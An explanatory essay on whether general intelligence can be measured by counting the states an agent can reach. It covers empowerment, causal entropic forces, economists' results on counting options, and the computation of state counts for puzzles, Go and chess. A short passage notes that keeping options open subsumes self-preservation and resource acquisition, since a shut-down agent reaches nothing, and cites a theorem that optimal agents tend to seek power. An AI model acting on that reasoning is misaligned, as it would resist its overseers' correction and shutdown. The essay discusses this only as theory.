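# Measuring general intelligence by counting reachable states: computability, the cost of restriction, and alternatives

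## What counting reachable states is meant to measure

Counting reachable states is a proposed way to measure how intelligent an agent is, where an agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. On this proposal, the more states of the world an agent can bring about, the more generally intelligent it is, whatever it wants. The idea belongs to agent foundations, a mostly theoretical field whose researchers try to describe precisely what agents are, what it means for them to have goals and how very capable ones would behave. Psychologists measure human intelligence with tests of ability, and engineers compare programs by their scores on tasks. Both methods require someone to choose the tasks first, which a count of reachable states would make unnecessary if it worked.

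### A world with 81 states

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a set of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The usual task is to move the whole stack to another peg, though any arrangement can serve as the target. Researchers who study planning like the puzzle because they can write it out in full. Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2023), in *Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making*, had people solve the four-disk version. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, gave the same version to an agent that used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to pick its moves.

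The pegs and disks are the environment, the part of the world on which the agent acts. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, at a chosen level of detail. Gupta and colleagues write a state as four digits, one for each disk from smallest to largest, and each digit gives the peg (0, 1 or 2) that holds the disk. 0000 means that all four disks are on the left peg, and 1110 means that the three smaller disks are on the middle peg and the largest is on the left. The digits don't need to record the order of the disks on a peg because the rules allow only one order. Four disks with three possible pegs each give 3⁴ = 81 states, which together make up the state space.

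In the puzzle, an action is a legal move. When the whole stack is on one peg, the agent has two actions, because only the smallest disk is free; in each of the other 78 states it has three. The transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. In the puzzle it is always 1 or 0, since a legal move cannot fail. For a robot arm that fails to move the disk one time in ten, it would be 0.9 for the intended state and 0.1 for the old one. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed, and the rule may involve chance. The horizon is the number of steps within which a state must be reached. Gupta and colleagues set their players' horizon at about one and a half times the number of moves in the shortest solution. States, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function together make up a Markov decision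 process.

An agent that starts at 0000 and may play any legal moves can reach 3 states within one move (including the starting state), 5 within two and 9 within three. Within seven moves it can reach all 27 arrangements of the three smaller disks, with the largest still in its starting position. An eighth move can shift the largest disk, which adds only two states. Within fifteen moves the agent can reach all 81 states.

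### The formal definition

A formal version of the count appears in work with a different purpose. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, wanted to train an artificial agent to help another agent whose goals it did not know, and their solution was to have the helper keep as many future states as possible open to the other. They needed a number for "as many as possible". Write $s_t$ for the present state, $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $S_{t+n}$ for the state $n$ steps ahead, which may be uncertain. The count is then

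$$DC^n(s_t) = \left|\{\, s : P(S_{t+n} = s \mid \pi, s_t) > 0 \,\}\right|$$

Franzmeyer and colleagues define an agent's discrete choice as the number of states it could be in after following its policy for $n$ steps from its present state. A state counts if its probability is above zero, however small.

The formula concerns the state exactly $n$ steps ahead, whereas a count within a horizon also includes states the agent could reach sooner. In the puzzle, the two counts differ only at one move. Exactly one move from 0000 there are 2 possible states instead of 3, because the agent cannot still be at 0000. From two moves on the counts are equal, because an agent that could reach a state sooner can use up its spare moves on the smallest disk.

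The fixed policy matters much more. An expert who always follows the shortest route from 0000 to 2222 is certain to be at 2222 after fifteen moves, so the expert's count is 1. A novice who picks among the legal moves at random could be in any of the 81 states by then, so the novice's count is 81. Franzmeyer and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the agent chooses better actions with higher probability but gives every action some chance. Under that assumption the expert scores 81 too, and the count no longer separates the two players. The count also doesn't reflect how unlikely some of the novice's states are. Only one sequence of fifteen moves leads from 0000 to 2222, and a random player finds it about once in 9.6 million attempts, but 2222 adds as much to the count as any other state. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the count discards information about probability,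 and add that one can hardly estimate it in practice in large or continuous state spaces.

Other versions leave the policy out and range over everything the agent could do:

$$N^n(s_t) = \left|\{\, s : P(S_{t+n} = s \mid a_t, \ldots, a_{t+n-1}, s_t) > 0 \text{ for some sequence of actions} \,\}\right|$$

At fifteen moves, this number is 81 for anyone who can lift a disk, including someone who has never seen the puzzle. It depends only on the puzzle and the player's physical ability to move the disks. Neither formula, as it stands, measures intelligence. A measure of intelligence should count something in between, namely the states that this particular agent would reach if it tried.

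### Why leave goals out of the score

The usual way of scoring agents ties the score to one goal, which makes a capable agent look unintelligent if it pursues a different one. Counting reachable states is meant to avoid this problem. Suppose a test awards points only for reaching 2222. A player who could produce any of the 81 arrangements but prefers 1111 gets nothing, while a player who has memorised a single route to 2222 gets full marks.

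The researcher Jessica Taylor made this complaint in "Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals", a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong. She argued that it would be a mistake to call a machine that fills the world with paperclips unintelligent because it makes few staples. She raised a related objection to the best-known formal definition, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent by the reward it earns across many environments, because earning reward is also a fixed goal. She roughly defined an agent's intelligence as the extent to which it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring energy, which are useful for almost any further purpose.

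The complaint draws on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. If he is right, a score on a single goal mixes an agent's intelligence with what it wants, and the two vary independently. Taylor has argued against a strong form of the thesis, but the complaint holds as long as capable agents sometimes want different things.

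Song and colleagues also point out that people have to design the tasks in today's tests of language model agents by hand, which is slow, and that a test with a few fixed end points can miss an agent that pursues something else. Such a test could also miss growth in ability.

A commenter on Taylor's essay suggested another definition, in which an intelligent agent forms representations of arbitrary goal states and steers towards them. The agent is more intelligent the broader the range of goal states it can successfully steer to, and the better it models its environment in order to do so. Taylor replied that this seemed close, but asked whether a paperclip maximiser really counts as able to reach states without many paperclips. He also named two related ideas, causal entropic forces and empowerment. The commenter answered that a goal state is within reach if reinforcement learning (training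 by reward) on that goal could give the agent policies that achieve it consistently.

Unlike both formulas above, that answer concerns the policies that the agent could learn, rather than the policy it follows now or every sequence of actions open to it. It also requires consistent success, whereas the formulas accept any probability above zero. The comment contains no formula. Counting states is the simplest way to turn "breadth" into a number, though perhaps not the only one, since a thousand states that barely differ are hardly a broad range.

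The two definitions in the exchange may be closer than they look. Franzmeyer and colleagues speculate that the ability to reach many future states is itself among the most general of the convergent instrumental goals. It covers self-preservation, because an agent that has shut down for good can reach no further states, and it covers resources wherever actions depend on them. In support, they cite a 2019 theorem of Turner and colleagues. Under this theorem, if one action leads to a set of future states and another leads to a larger set that contains a copy of the first, the second action is optimal for most ways of assigning rewards. The theorem describes what optimal agents tend to seek, and it gives much weaker grounds for inferring high intelligence from having many options. Winning the lottery, for example, lets a person bring about far more states without making them more intelligent.

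### Where the idea comes from

The idea that options are worth counting goes back at least to 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, looked for a general function that could guide an animal or a robot without being redesigned for each task. They noticed that chimpanzees compete for status, people for money, and Othello players for mobility, the number of moves open to them. In each case the agent reaches a position from which it could do many different things. They summarized this as a rule of thumb, "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and gave a way to measure it called empowerment, which is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can transmit to its later sensor readings. Empowerment takes into account all sequences of actions, so it measures what the agent could do in principle. An agent with a hundred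 actions has zero empowerment if they all have the same perceived result.

In simple worlds without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach in a given number of steps. Klyubin and colleagues calculated that an agent on an unlimited grid that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. That makes 5 cells for one step, 13 for two and 61 for five, and the base-2 logarithm of 61 is about 5.93 bits. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 different sequences of actions, but many of them end in the same cell, and each cell is counted only once. A later introduction, *Empowerment* (2013), uses a maze of ten cells by ten. There the five-step values for the same agent, with the same abilities, run from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 to about 46 cells, depending on where it stands. Empowerment began as a way to compare situations, and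 using it to compare agents needs its own justification.

The other idea that Taylor named comes from physics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed that intelligent-looking behaviour could arise in a physical system pushed towards conditions that keep many futures open. Their unit is the path, the whole course that the system takes over a period τ, and for a system now in condition X they define

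$$S_c(X, \tau) = -k_B \int \Pr(x(t) \mid x(0)) \, \ln \Pr(x(t) \mid x(0)) \, \mathcal{D}x(t)$$

The integral runs over all possible paths x(t) that start at the present point x(0), and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. This quantity, called the causal path entropy S_c, is large when the system could take many different paths with similar probability. The causal entropic force, F = T_c ∇S_c, pushes the system towards positions where this entropy is greater, and the constant T_c sets the strength of the push.

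Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force in four small mechanical systems. A particle in a box moved to the centre, where it was farthest from the walls. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and kept it upright. In an imitation of tool-use tests for animals, a disk too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disk into it, which freed a third disk inside. In the last simulation, two disks in separate compartments pulled opposite ends of a string at the same time, which brought an object within reach. They gave none of the systems a goal, and Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that the software determines its own objective.

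These striking results came from carefully prepared conditions. For the string puzzle, the researchers chose masses and drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone. The behaviours appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's own dynamics and the horizon was long enough; for the cart, τ had to exceed the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle. The force also depends on the probabilities of the system's actual future paths, so the large disk did not have to learn how tubes work. A living animal would first have to learn a model of its world, as Wissner-Gross and Freer recognise when they discuss how real agents might estimate the force.

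In the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a commenter objected that Polani already had an essentially identical concept in empowerment. The two quantities are related but different. Path entropy includes variety from any source, so a particle moved around by noise has a lot of it, while empowerment includes only the variety that the agent's actions produce. The causal entropic force vanishes when the system and its environment are fully deterministic, which is the case in which empowerment equals the logarithm of the state count. Paths are also more numerous than states. In the Tower of Hanoi, there are 6 ways to play two moves from 0000, leading to 5 states. There are millions of ways to play fifteen moves, but still only 81 states.

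A four-disk puzzle has only 81 states, but each further disk triples the count, to 243 for five disks and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Even a twenty-disk puzzle is far simpler than a kitchen. Can anyone compute the count for an environment of realistic size? If one restricts the state space to make the work manageable, how large is the error, and do the agents stay in the same order? Could some other quantity measure the same thing without a list of states, or would it need a similar list, such as a set of goals or a choice of test environments? All three answers depend on how one defines a state and on what it takes to say that an agent can reach one.

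## Deciding what counts as a state and as reaching it

The rules of the Tower of Hanoi more or less settle what a state is. Elsewhere someone has to choose a definition, and different definitions give different counts for the same agent in the same environment. The choice can also change which of two agents scores higher, which is a more serious problem because a measure of intelligence is mainly used to compare agents.

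### How finely to tell states apart

The puzzle has 81 states if the description records only which peg holds each disk. A coarser description might record only the number of disks on each peg, which leaves 15 states, or only the position of the largest disk, which leaves 3. A finer one might also record which way each disk faces. If every disk has an arrow that can point north, east, south or west, each of the 81 arrangements splits into 4⁴ = 256, and the puzzle has 20,736 states.

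The choice of description can reverse a comparison. Suppose robot A can move every disk, but its gripper does not rotate, so the arrows on the disks always point north. Robot B can move only the two smallest disks but can also turn them freely. If only the pegs matter, A reaches 81 states and B reaches 9. If the arrows matter too, A still reaches 81 but B reaches 9 × 16 = 144, although few people would conclude that B is more intelligent.

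*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), a short paper from a research event called the Agency Challenge, makes the objection with grains of sand. Unless one is very careful about which states to treat as distinct, anyone could inflate a person's count by offering astronomically many ways to rearrange the sand in a desert. Ten distinguishable grains in a row can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, 44,800 times the number of states in the puzzle. In the paper's more extreme case, someone is given a million new ways to make themselves suffer. The arrangements of sand are too alike to matter. The ways to suffer may differ a great deal, but nobody would use them.

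The paper also gives a small example from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid and cannot pull them back. A person wants to get a box onto targets in a corridor, but cannot move it out of a tight spot without trapping it. A helper, present for only five steps, can push the box into either the corridor or a large room. The person could then put the box in 8 places in the room, but only 2 or 3 in the corridor. A helper that maximises this count chooses the room, and the person can never get the box from there to the targets.

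Irrelevant details do less harm when all agents control them equally well. If everyone who plays the puzzle can also put ten grains of sand in any order, the sand multiplies every count by 3,628,800 but doesn't change the ranking. The harm comes from details that agents control unequally, such as the arrows, and real agents differ in most of what they can do.

Many properties of the real world, such as position and temperature, vary continuously, so there is no natural list of states. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024), which presents a formal model of agents, treats states as discrete because any digital agent must at some level work with rounded values. This supports rounding for a given machine but doesn't determine how finely to round. A robot that can put a cup anywhere on a table one metre square reaches 10,000 positions if we record them to the centimetre and a million if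 we record them to the millimetre. Economists who face the same difficulty with continuous options sometimes measure the volume of a set instead of counting its members, but volume depends on the scale. The range from 10 to 100 watts is ten times as wide as the range from 1 to 10 watts on a linear scale, but the two are equally wide on a logarithmic scale.

One could also let each agent supply its own description. In *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, an agent considers only a part of the full state space, limited by its knowledge, memory and computing power. Its intelligence depends on the size of that part and on how rationally it chooses its actions. This approach has some merit, since a chess master sees distinctions that a beginner misses. But the sizes are comparable only if all the parts come from the same state space. Otherwise a thermostat that stores temperatures to six decimal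 places would outscore one that rounds to whole degrees. Agents that act through language complicate the comparison further, because many differently worded texts can describe one state.

### Possible or deliberate

A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and any of them can be reached from any other in at most 20 turns. If a measure counts every possible position, a toddler and a champion get the same score, as do a novice and an expert at the Tower of Hanoi. The difference in skill appears only when they are asked to reach a particular position. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* concludes that a good measure should record whether agents can achieve particular states when they try to.

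One can write this down with an attainment probability, the chance that an agent reaches a given goal when it pursues that goal. Let the goal be a single state $g$, let $n$ be the horizon, and choose a threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The count becomes

$$N_\theta = \left|\{\, g : P(\text{the agent reaches } g \text{ within } n \text{ steps} \mid \text{it pursues } g) \ge \theta \,\}\right|$$

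This comes closer to measuring intelligence than either formula in the previous section, but the result depends a good deal on the threshold. Suppose two players start with all four disks on the left peg and have fifteen moves. The clumsy player knows the shortest route to every arrangement but fumbles one move in ten, and a fumble ruins the attempt, so the chance of completing a route of $k$ moves is $0.9^k$. The careful player fumbles only one move in a hundred but has never learned to move the largest disk.

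| Required chance of success | Clumsy player | Careful player |
|---|---|---|
| Anything above zero | 81 | 27 |
| 20% | 81 | 27 |
| 50% | 19 | 27 |
| 90% | 3 | 27 |

The clumsy player is far ahead with a threshold of 20% and far behind with one of 90%. The appropriate threshold depends on the activity. A high threshold makes sense for surgery, and a low one for research, where one success in five may justify the failures.

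The threshold's effect also depends on the level of detail. A person with a slightly unsteady hand can nearly always put a cup on the right square centimetre of a table, but will hit the right square millimetre only about one time in a hundred. Switching from square centimetres to square millimetres therefore raises the number of positions the person could possibly reach from 10,000 to a million, but lowers the number they can reach at least 90% of the time from 10,000 to zero. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* suggests that near misses should almost count, which leads to scoring agents by expected utility over a range of possible goals instead of by the number of states they can reach.

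Even with a sensible threshold, the count can jump out of proportion to any gain in intelligence. Someone who has only learned to solve a Rubik's Cube can deliberately produce one position, the solved one. If they then realise that they can produce any other position by working out how to solve it and reversing those moves from the solved cube, that one good idea raises their count from 1 to 43 quintillion.

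Chaotic systems cause a similar problem on a larger scale. In the paper's example, an agent with a little energy to spare can push three stars that orbit one another. Tiny nudges now lead to very different arrangements in the distant future, so the agent could bring about an enormous number of states, although it has no idea which nudge leads where. If small differences double every day, two nudges that differ by a millionth of a unit lead to states about one unit apart after twenty days. Making the world more chaotic would therefore raise every agent's count. The threshold removes this effect, since an agent that cannot predict the stars will almost never hit a particular arrangement on purpose. An agent that could calculate their paths precisely enough would deserve its high score, because it could steer them with very little energy.

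### An agent that wants something else

The new formula includes the condition that the agent pursues $g$, but some agents never would. Taylor raised this problem by asking whether a paperclip maximiser can reach states without many paperclips. If we test only what the machine does of its own accord, we will count few states other than worlds full of paperclips. The count then mixes ability with preference, which it was supposed to avoid.

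Taylor offered a tentative solution. If the machine divides into a goal module and the rest of the agent, the rest could steer towards many different states even though the whole agent could not. In traditional chess programs, for example, one part searches through possible moves and another evaluates the resulting positions, so a programmer can reverse the evaluation and the same search will look for ways to lose. But a neural network trained on a single task may have no separate part that holds its goal, and it is doubtful whether people have one.

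The commenter's answer, that a goal state is within reach if reinforcement learning could give the agent policies that achieve it consistently, needs no such division. It does need a limit on the training. The paperclip maximiser goes on making paperclips if it gets no training, but if training is unlimited, a novice who has never seen the Tower of Hanoi counts as a master of it, and the measure describes what a training method could make of the agent. Another contributor to LessWrong has suggested giving less weight to success that requires larger modifications. A weather vane points into the wind very well, but testers would have to rebuild it before it could do anything else, whereas a very general agent might need only an instruction. The contributor conceded that there is no settled way to measure the size of a modification, though information content might work for text instructions.

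Testers could also leave the machine's goal alone and reward it for reaching a state. A paperclip maximiser will clear a room of paperclips if it expects to get more of them elsewhere in return. This would work if a state describes only the room, but if it describes the whole world, there is no elsewhere. Taylor's own definition, in *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, avoids this problem by using convergent instrumental goals. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser both need energy, so testers can compare them without asking either to act against its goal. But the comparison covers only the part of the state space where their instrumental goals coincide.

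### Mind and body

The grid agent that reaches 61 cells in five steps would reach only 11 if it could no longer step east or west, even though its reasoning would be unchanged. A contributor to LessWrong makes the same point about an agent that loses its legs. The agent can now achieve fewer goals in many environments, so it has lost competence, which the contributor defines as the ability to achieve goals in an environment. Competence depends not only on intelligence but also on sensors, limbs, memory and processing speed. On this view, calling companies superintelligent because they achieve more than individuals is a mistake, since a company acts on the world through very different means.

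Two extreme cases show that the number of states an agent can reach may be a poor guide to its intelligence. The same contributor imagines an agent that directly controls every component of its environment. It could reach any state by copying it into place, without perceiving or planning anything. In reply, a commenter describes a system that observes the world and forms highly accurate beliefs about it but cannot bring about any state. Many people would call that system very intelligent.

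The obvious remedy is to give every agent the same body. Legg and Hutter's definition effectively does this by treating the body as part of the environment, so the agent only sends instructions. In the Tower of Hanoi, a person, a planning program and a language model can all name their moves, and someone else can carry them out. Differences in their counts then come from how they choose moves. It is less clear what body an octopus and a company could share. A shared body can also suit one mind better than another. For example, an agent that has spent years walking will at first be bad at controlling wheels.

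The contributor separates mind from body, and then separates intelligence from the mind's other abilities. An agent may act from something like a lookup table, act from a model of its environment, or be able to improve its models. The contributor calls only the last of these abilities intelligence. In the four-disk puzzle, an agent can play perfectly from a table with 6,480 entries, one for each pair of a present state and a different target. It reaches all 81 states, as does an agent that works out every route for itself. A commenter objected that most people use the word intelligence for any mental capacity, including planning with models one already has. Even in that broader sense, looking up an entry in a table is hardly a sign of intelligence, and counting reachable states in one familiar environment cannot distinguish it from planning.

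### What economists found about counting options

Welfare economists have studied the counting of options for decades to measure how much freedom of choice a person has. They compare menus, the sets of options from which the person can choose. Their results also apply to state counts if we read "option" as "state that the agent can bring about".

The central result is due to Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. They consider any consistent ranking of finite menus that satisfies three conditions:

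- **No choice.** All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, whatever the option is.
- **More is better.** A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them ranks higher, or whether they are equal.

Only the ranking by number of options satisfies all three conditions. By the no-choice condition, {a} and {b} rank equally, and adding c to both shows that {a, c} and {b, c} do too. Likewise, {c} and {d} rank equally, and adding b to both shows that {b, c} and {b, d} do too. So {a, c} and {b, d} rank equally, although they share no options. Repeating the step shows that all menus of the same size rank equally. The menu {a, b} ranks above {a}, so adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c}. In the same way, every further option improves a menu, so a larger menu always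 ranks above a smaller one.

The theorem is useful to critics as well as supporters, because anyone who rejects counting must also reject at least one of the conditions. Pattanaik and Xu thought the rule naive. In their example, a train and a blue car offer equal freedom when each is the only option. Independence implies that the two menus still offer equal freedom after a red car is added to each. But a choice between a train and a red car seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one. This is the objection about grains of sand, and it counts against independence because how much freedom the red car adds depends on what else is on the menu.

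Amartya Sen attacked the other two conditions. He imagined one person who may walk home normally but not hop on one leg, and another who may hop but not walk. Each has one option, but Sen thought it absurd to call them equally free. A person who can already walk home also gains little from permission to hop. The no-choice condition looks even less plausible for a measure of intelligence than for a measure of freedom. An agent that can only leave the disks where they are and an agent that can only move the whole stack to another peg each control one state, but moving the stack takes at least fifteen well-chosen moves.

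Jones and Sugden showed that ignoring worthless options is incompatible with the no-choice condition, under which all single-option menus offer equal freedom. They call an option significant if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything else on the menu, and they propose that adding a significant option increases freedom while adding any other option leaves it unchanged. Suppose that every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to a menu of hopping then increases freedom, but adding hopping to a menu of walking does not. Both additions produce the same menu, so walking alone must offer more freedom than hopping alone, which contradicts the no-choice condition.

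The replies therefore each drop at least one of the conditions. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy gave assumptions under which each option has a numerical weight and the freedom of a menu is the sum of its options' weights. Counting is the special case in which all the weights are equal. Small weights would handle the grains of sand and the million ways to suffer, but fixed weights cannot handle the cars, because a red car adds the same amount to every menu, whatever else is on it. Replies based on diversity drop independence instead. In later work, Pattanaik and Xu started from a judgement about which options are similar, and other economists compare the range the options span, so that two very different options can outweigh several that are nearly the same.

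All these methods require someone to supply weights or similarities. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, try to derive the similarities from preferences. They study voting systems and rules for assigning goods in which nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. A person's menu is the set of outcomes that would result from the different preferences they could report, with everyone else's reports fixed. This resembles Taylor's proposal to change the goal and keep the rest of the agent, except that the rule produces the outcome for the person, whereas an agent in the world has to work out how to reach it. Basteck and Lojkine then treat two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference they might have, and count what remains. When a rule gives each person one object, for example, they count the objects a person could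 receive and ignore who gets the others.

Applied to states, the method merges two arrangements of sand if no possible goal distinguishes them. If somebody might want a particular grain on the left, the two arrangements stay separate, and if every goal is allowed, no states merge. This is awkward for supporters of counting who accept the orthogonality thesis, because they believe an intelligent agent could have almost any goal. They can merge the arrangements only by excluding some goals, so someone still has to choose which goals to allow.

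### What a definition has to state

A number of reachable states means little until its author has specified:

- which features of the environment make up a state, and how finely to record each of them, with the same description for every agent;
- the starting state and the horizon;
- how likely the agent must be to reach a state that it pursues;
- how testers may redirect an agent that wants something else, and how much training or modification they may use;
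- which sensors and actions the agent has, and whether all agents share them;
- whether every state counts as one, and if not, where the weights or similarities come from.

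## Finding out whether the count can be computed

Once these details are settled, the state count is a definite number, and there are three ways to look for it. Enumeration lists the states one by one. Counting computes how many there are, perhaps without listing any. Estimation gives an approximate number, ideally with a margin of error. Some counts are easy to compute even though the list of states is too long for any computer to hold.

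Most known methods apply to the states an environment permits, meaning those that some sequence of actions would bring about. Finding out which of those states a particular agent achieves takes a different kind of work.

### Listing states by breadth-first search

Breadth-first search is the standard way to list the states within reach of a starting state. A program keeps a record of all the states found so far, and a queue of states whose moves it has not yet tried. For the four-disk Tower of Hanoi, the search goes like this:

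1. Put the starting state, 0000, in the record and in the queue.
2. Take the first state out of the queue and work out where each legal move leads. From 0000, the smallest disk can move to give 1000 or 2000.
3. Add any result that is not in the record to the record and to the end of the queue. The record now holds 3 states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. From 1000, two of the three moves lead to states already in the record, and the third leads to 1200. From 2000, the only new state is 2100. The record now holds the 5 states within two moves of the start.
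5. Stop when the queue is empty, or when every state left in it is as many moves from the start as the horizon allows.

Each state enters the queue only once, so the search time is roughly the number of states multiplied by the number of actions in each. The full search of the puzzle tries 240 moves. Memory use also grows with the number of states, because the program has to recognise the ones it has already found. With twenty disks, storing one bit for each of the 3.5 billion states takes 436 megabytes, which would fit on a phone. With forty disks, it would take 1.5 million terabytes, and a computer that handled a billion states a second would need 385 years to finish the search.

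Everyday environments reach such sizes quickly. Suppose a description of a kitchen uses only features with two values, such as whether a cupboard is open or a burner is lit. Each new feature doubles the number of combinations, so n features give 2ⁿ states. Ten features give 1,024 states, and a hundred give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Listing that many at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information and has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. Hibbard concludes that the universe has no more than 2 to the power 10⁹⁰ states. That number is finite but far too large to list. Even a list of all the settings of 300 light switches would have more entries than the universe has bits, and with 400 switches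 the entries would outnumber the operations.

### Counting without a list

The Tower of Hanoi with n disks has 3^n reachable states, because each disk can be on any of the three pegs and legal moves connect all the arrangements. This formula gives the count immediately, even for forty disks.

The Rubik's cube takes a little more work because turning its faces does not produce every arrangement of its pieces. Someone who took the cube apart could put the 8 corner pieces back in 8! orders with 3 orientations each, and the 12 edge pieces in 12! orders with 2 orientations each. But turning the faces can never twist a single corner, flip a single edge or swap just two pieces. These restrictions divide the total by 3, 2 and 2:

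$$\frac{8! \times 3^8 \times 12! \times 2^{12}}{3 \times 2 \times 2} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{19}$$

Listing the positions at a billion a second would take about 1,370 years. The calculation is short because the turns form a mathematical group, which means a player can make any turn in any position and always undo it.

The board game Go has less symmetry. Each of a standard board's 361 points is empty or holds a black or white stone, and a position is legal if every connected group of stones of one colour touches at least one empty point. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) report in *Combinatorics of Go* that programmers tried checking every arrangement in the 1990s. A week of computing would have been enough for a five-by-five board, but a six-by-six board would have taken more than 10,000 times as long.

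They found the exact number for the full board by dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by building up answers to smaller ones. The method is easiest to see on a board with a single row, where it fills in the points from left to right and keeps three running totals. One total counts the positions whose last point is empty, another counts those whose last point holds a stone in a group that already touches an empty point, and the third counts those whose last point holds a stone in a group that does not yet touch one.

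| Points filled | Last point empty | Last group touches an empty point | Last group does not yet | Legal positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 19 | 22 | 12 | 41 |

Each line is calculated from the one above. An empty point can come after anything, so its total is the sum of the three totals in the line above. A stone's group touches an empty point if the stone comes right after an empty point, where it can be either colour, or if it joins a group of its own colour that already touches an empty point. On the fourth line, this gives 2 × 7 + 8 = 22. The number of legal positions is the sum of the first two totals. For a row of 100 points, this method takes a hundred steps instead of checking about 5 × 10⁴⁷ arrangements.

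On a full board, the program moves point by point across the columns and keeps track of the edge of the filled region: the colours along it, which groups on it still lack an empty point, and which of their stones are connected. Partly filled boards that match in these respects can be completed in the same ways, so the program stores only the number of boards of each kind. For the standard board, Tromp and Farnebäck needed up to 363 billion totals at a time, over 250,000 hours of processor time and 30 petabytes of disk traffic. The answer is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰, which is more positions than could be listed with all the operations the universe has performed, by Lloyd's estimate.

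Tromp and Farnebäck also proved that play can lead from the empty board to every legal position, so their count of legal positions was a count of reachable states. But reaching every position requires both players to cooperate, since one may have to pass repeatedly while the other places stones. A player whose opponent is trying to win can bring about far fewer positions.

### Estimating the number by random sampling

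Dynamic programming has not worked for chess, and John Tromp told the technology magazine Motherboard in 2016 that nobody would ever know the exact number of legal positions. He did not know the order of magnitude at the time, but a few years later he had a good estimate, which he describes in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (2025).

Tromp first constructed a set of about 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ positions that is certain to include all the legal ones. He then numbered the positions so that a program can produce the position for any given number. Picking a number at random therefore gives every position the same chance of selection. Tromp drew two million positions and, with the help of other programmers, determined whether each was legal by finding either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game does. About 5.5% were legal. Multiplying this fraction by the size of the set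 gives an estimate of 4.82 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, with a margin of error of 0.03 × 10⁴⁴ at 95% confidence.

The method works only because the set it samples from is so small. Peter Österlund, who wrote the program that checked the samples, pointed out that if any square could hold any piece or none, there would be about 2 × 10⁷¹ arrangements. Only one in about 4 × 10²⁶ of those would be legal, so a sample of two million would almost certainly contain no legal arrangements.

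Every position must also have the same chance of being drawn. A chess programmer suggested choosing a random number of pieces and placing them one at a time on random squares. Tromp replied that this would favour some kinds of position over others, and that there would be no good way to estimate the resulting error.

Go provides a check on sampling because an estimate came before the exact count. Tromp and Farnebäck report that an early simulation by Achim Flammenkamp gave 2.089 × 10¹⁷⁰, within half a percent of the exact count. They used a more refined sampling method for boards too large to count exactly, up to 99 by 99 points.

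An ordinary kitchen lacks the structure that makes these methods work. A cook cannot unbreak an egg, so the actions don't form a group. Blowing a fuse in the hall stops the oven, so one cannot summarise half of the house by the features along a narrow boundary. Random sampling may fail because reachable settings are too rare to turn up, even though random settings of n features are easy to draw. Somebody would also have to work out whether each setting drawn is reachable. On the internet, nobody could even write down a complete list of features, because people add new programs and pages all the time.

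### How hard it is to tell whether a state is reachable

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) examines how hard it is to tell whether an agent can reach a goal. STRIPS is a simple notation for planning problems. It describes an environment using actions and conditions that are either true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. A description with a hundred conditions may fit on a few pages but can define 2¹⁰⁰ states.

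Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description, with no limit on time. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

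Planning needs little memory because a program can check a route without recording every state along it. To find out whether an agent can get from A to B in sixteen moves, the program tries every state as a halfway point and checks whether eight moves are enough for each half. It splits the eight moves into fours, and so on down to single moves. It stores only the halfway points it is currently trying, about a hundred in an environment with 2¹⁰⁰ states. But the method can be slow. In the four-disk puzzle, finding out whether one state can be reached from another in sixteen moves could take 689 million checks, whereas breadth-first search finds every reachable state after trying 240 moves.

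A program can use the same method to produce the state count, by testing every state in turn and counting the reachable ones. The count is therefore computable in the mathematical sense for any environment with finitely many states and a known description, but the computation may take far too long to be useful.

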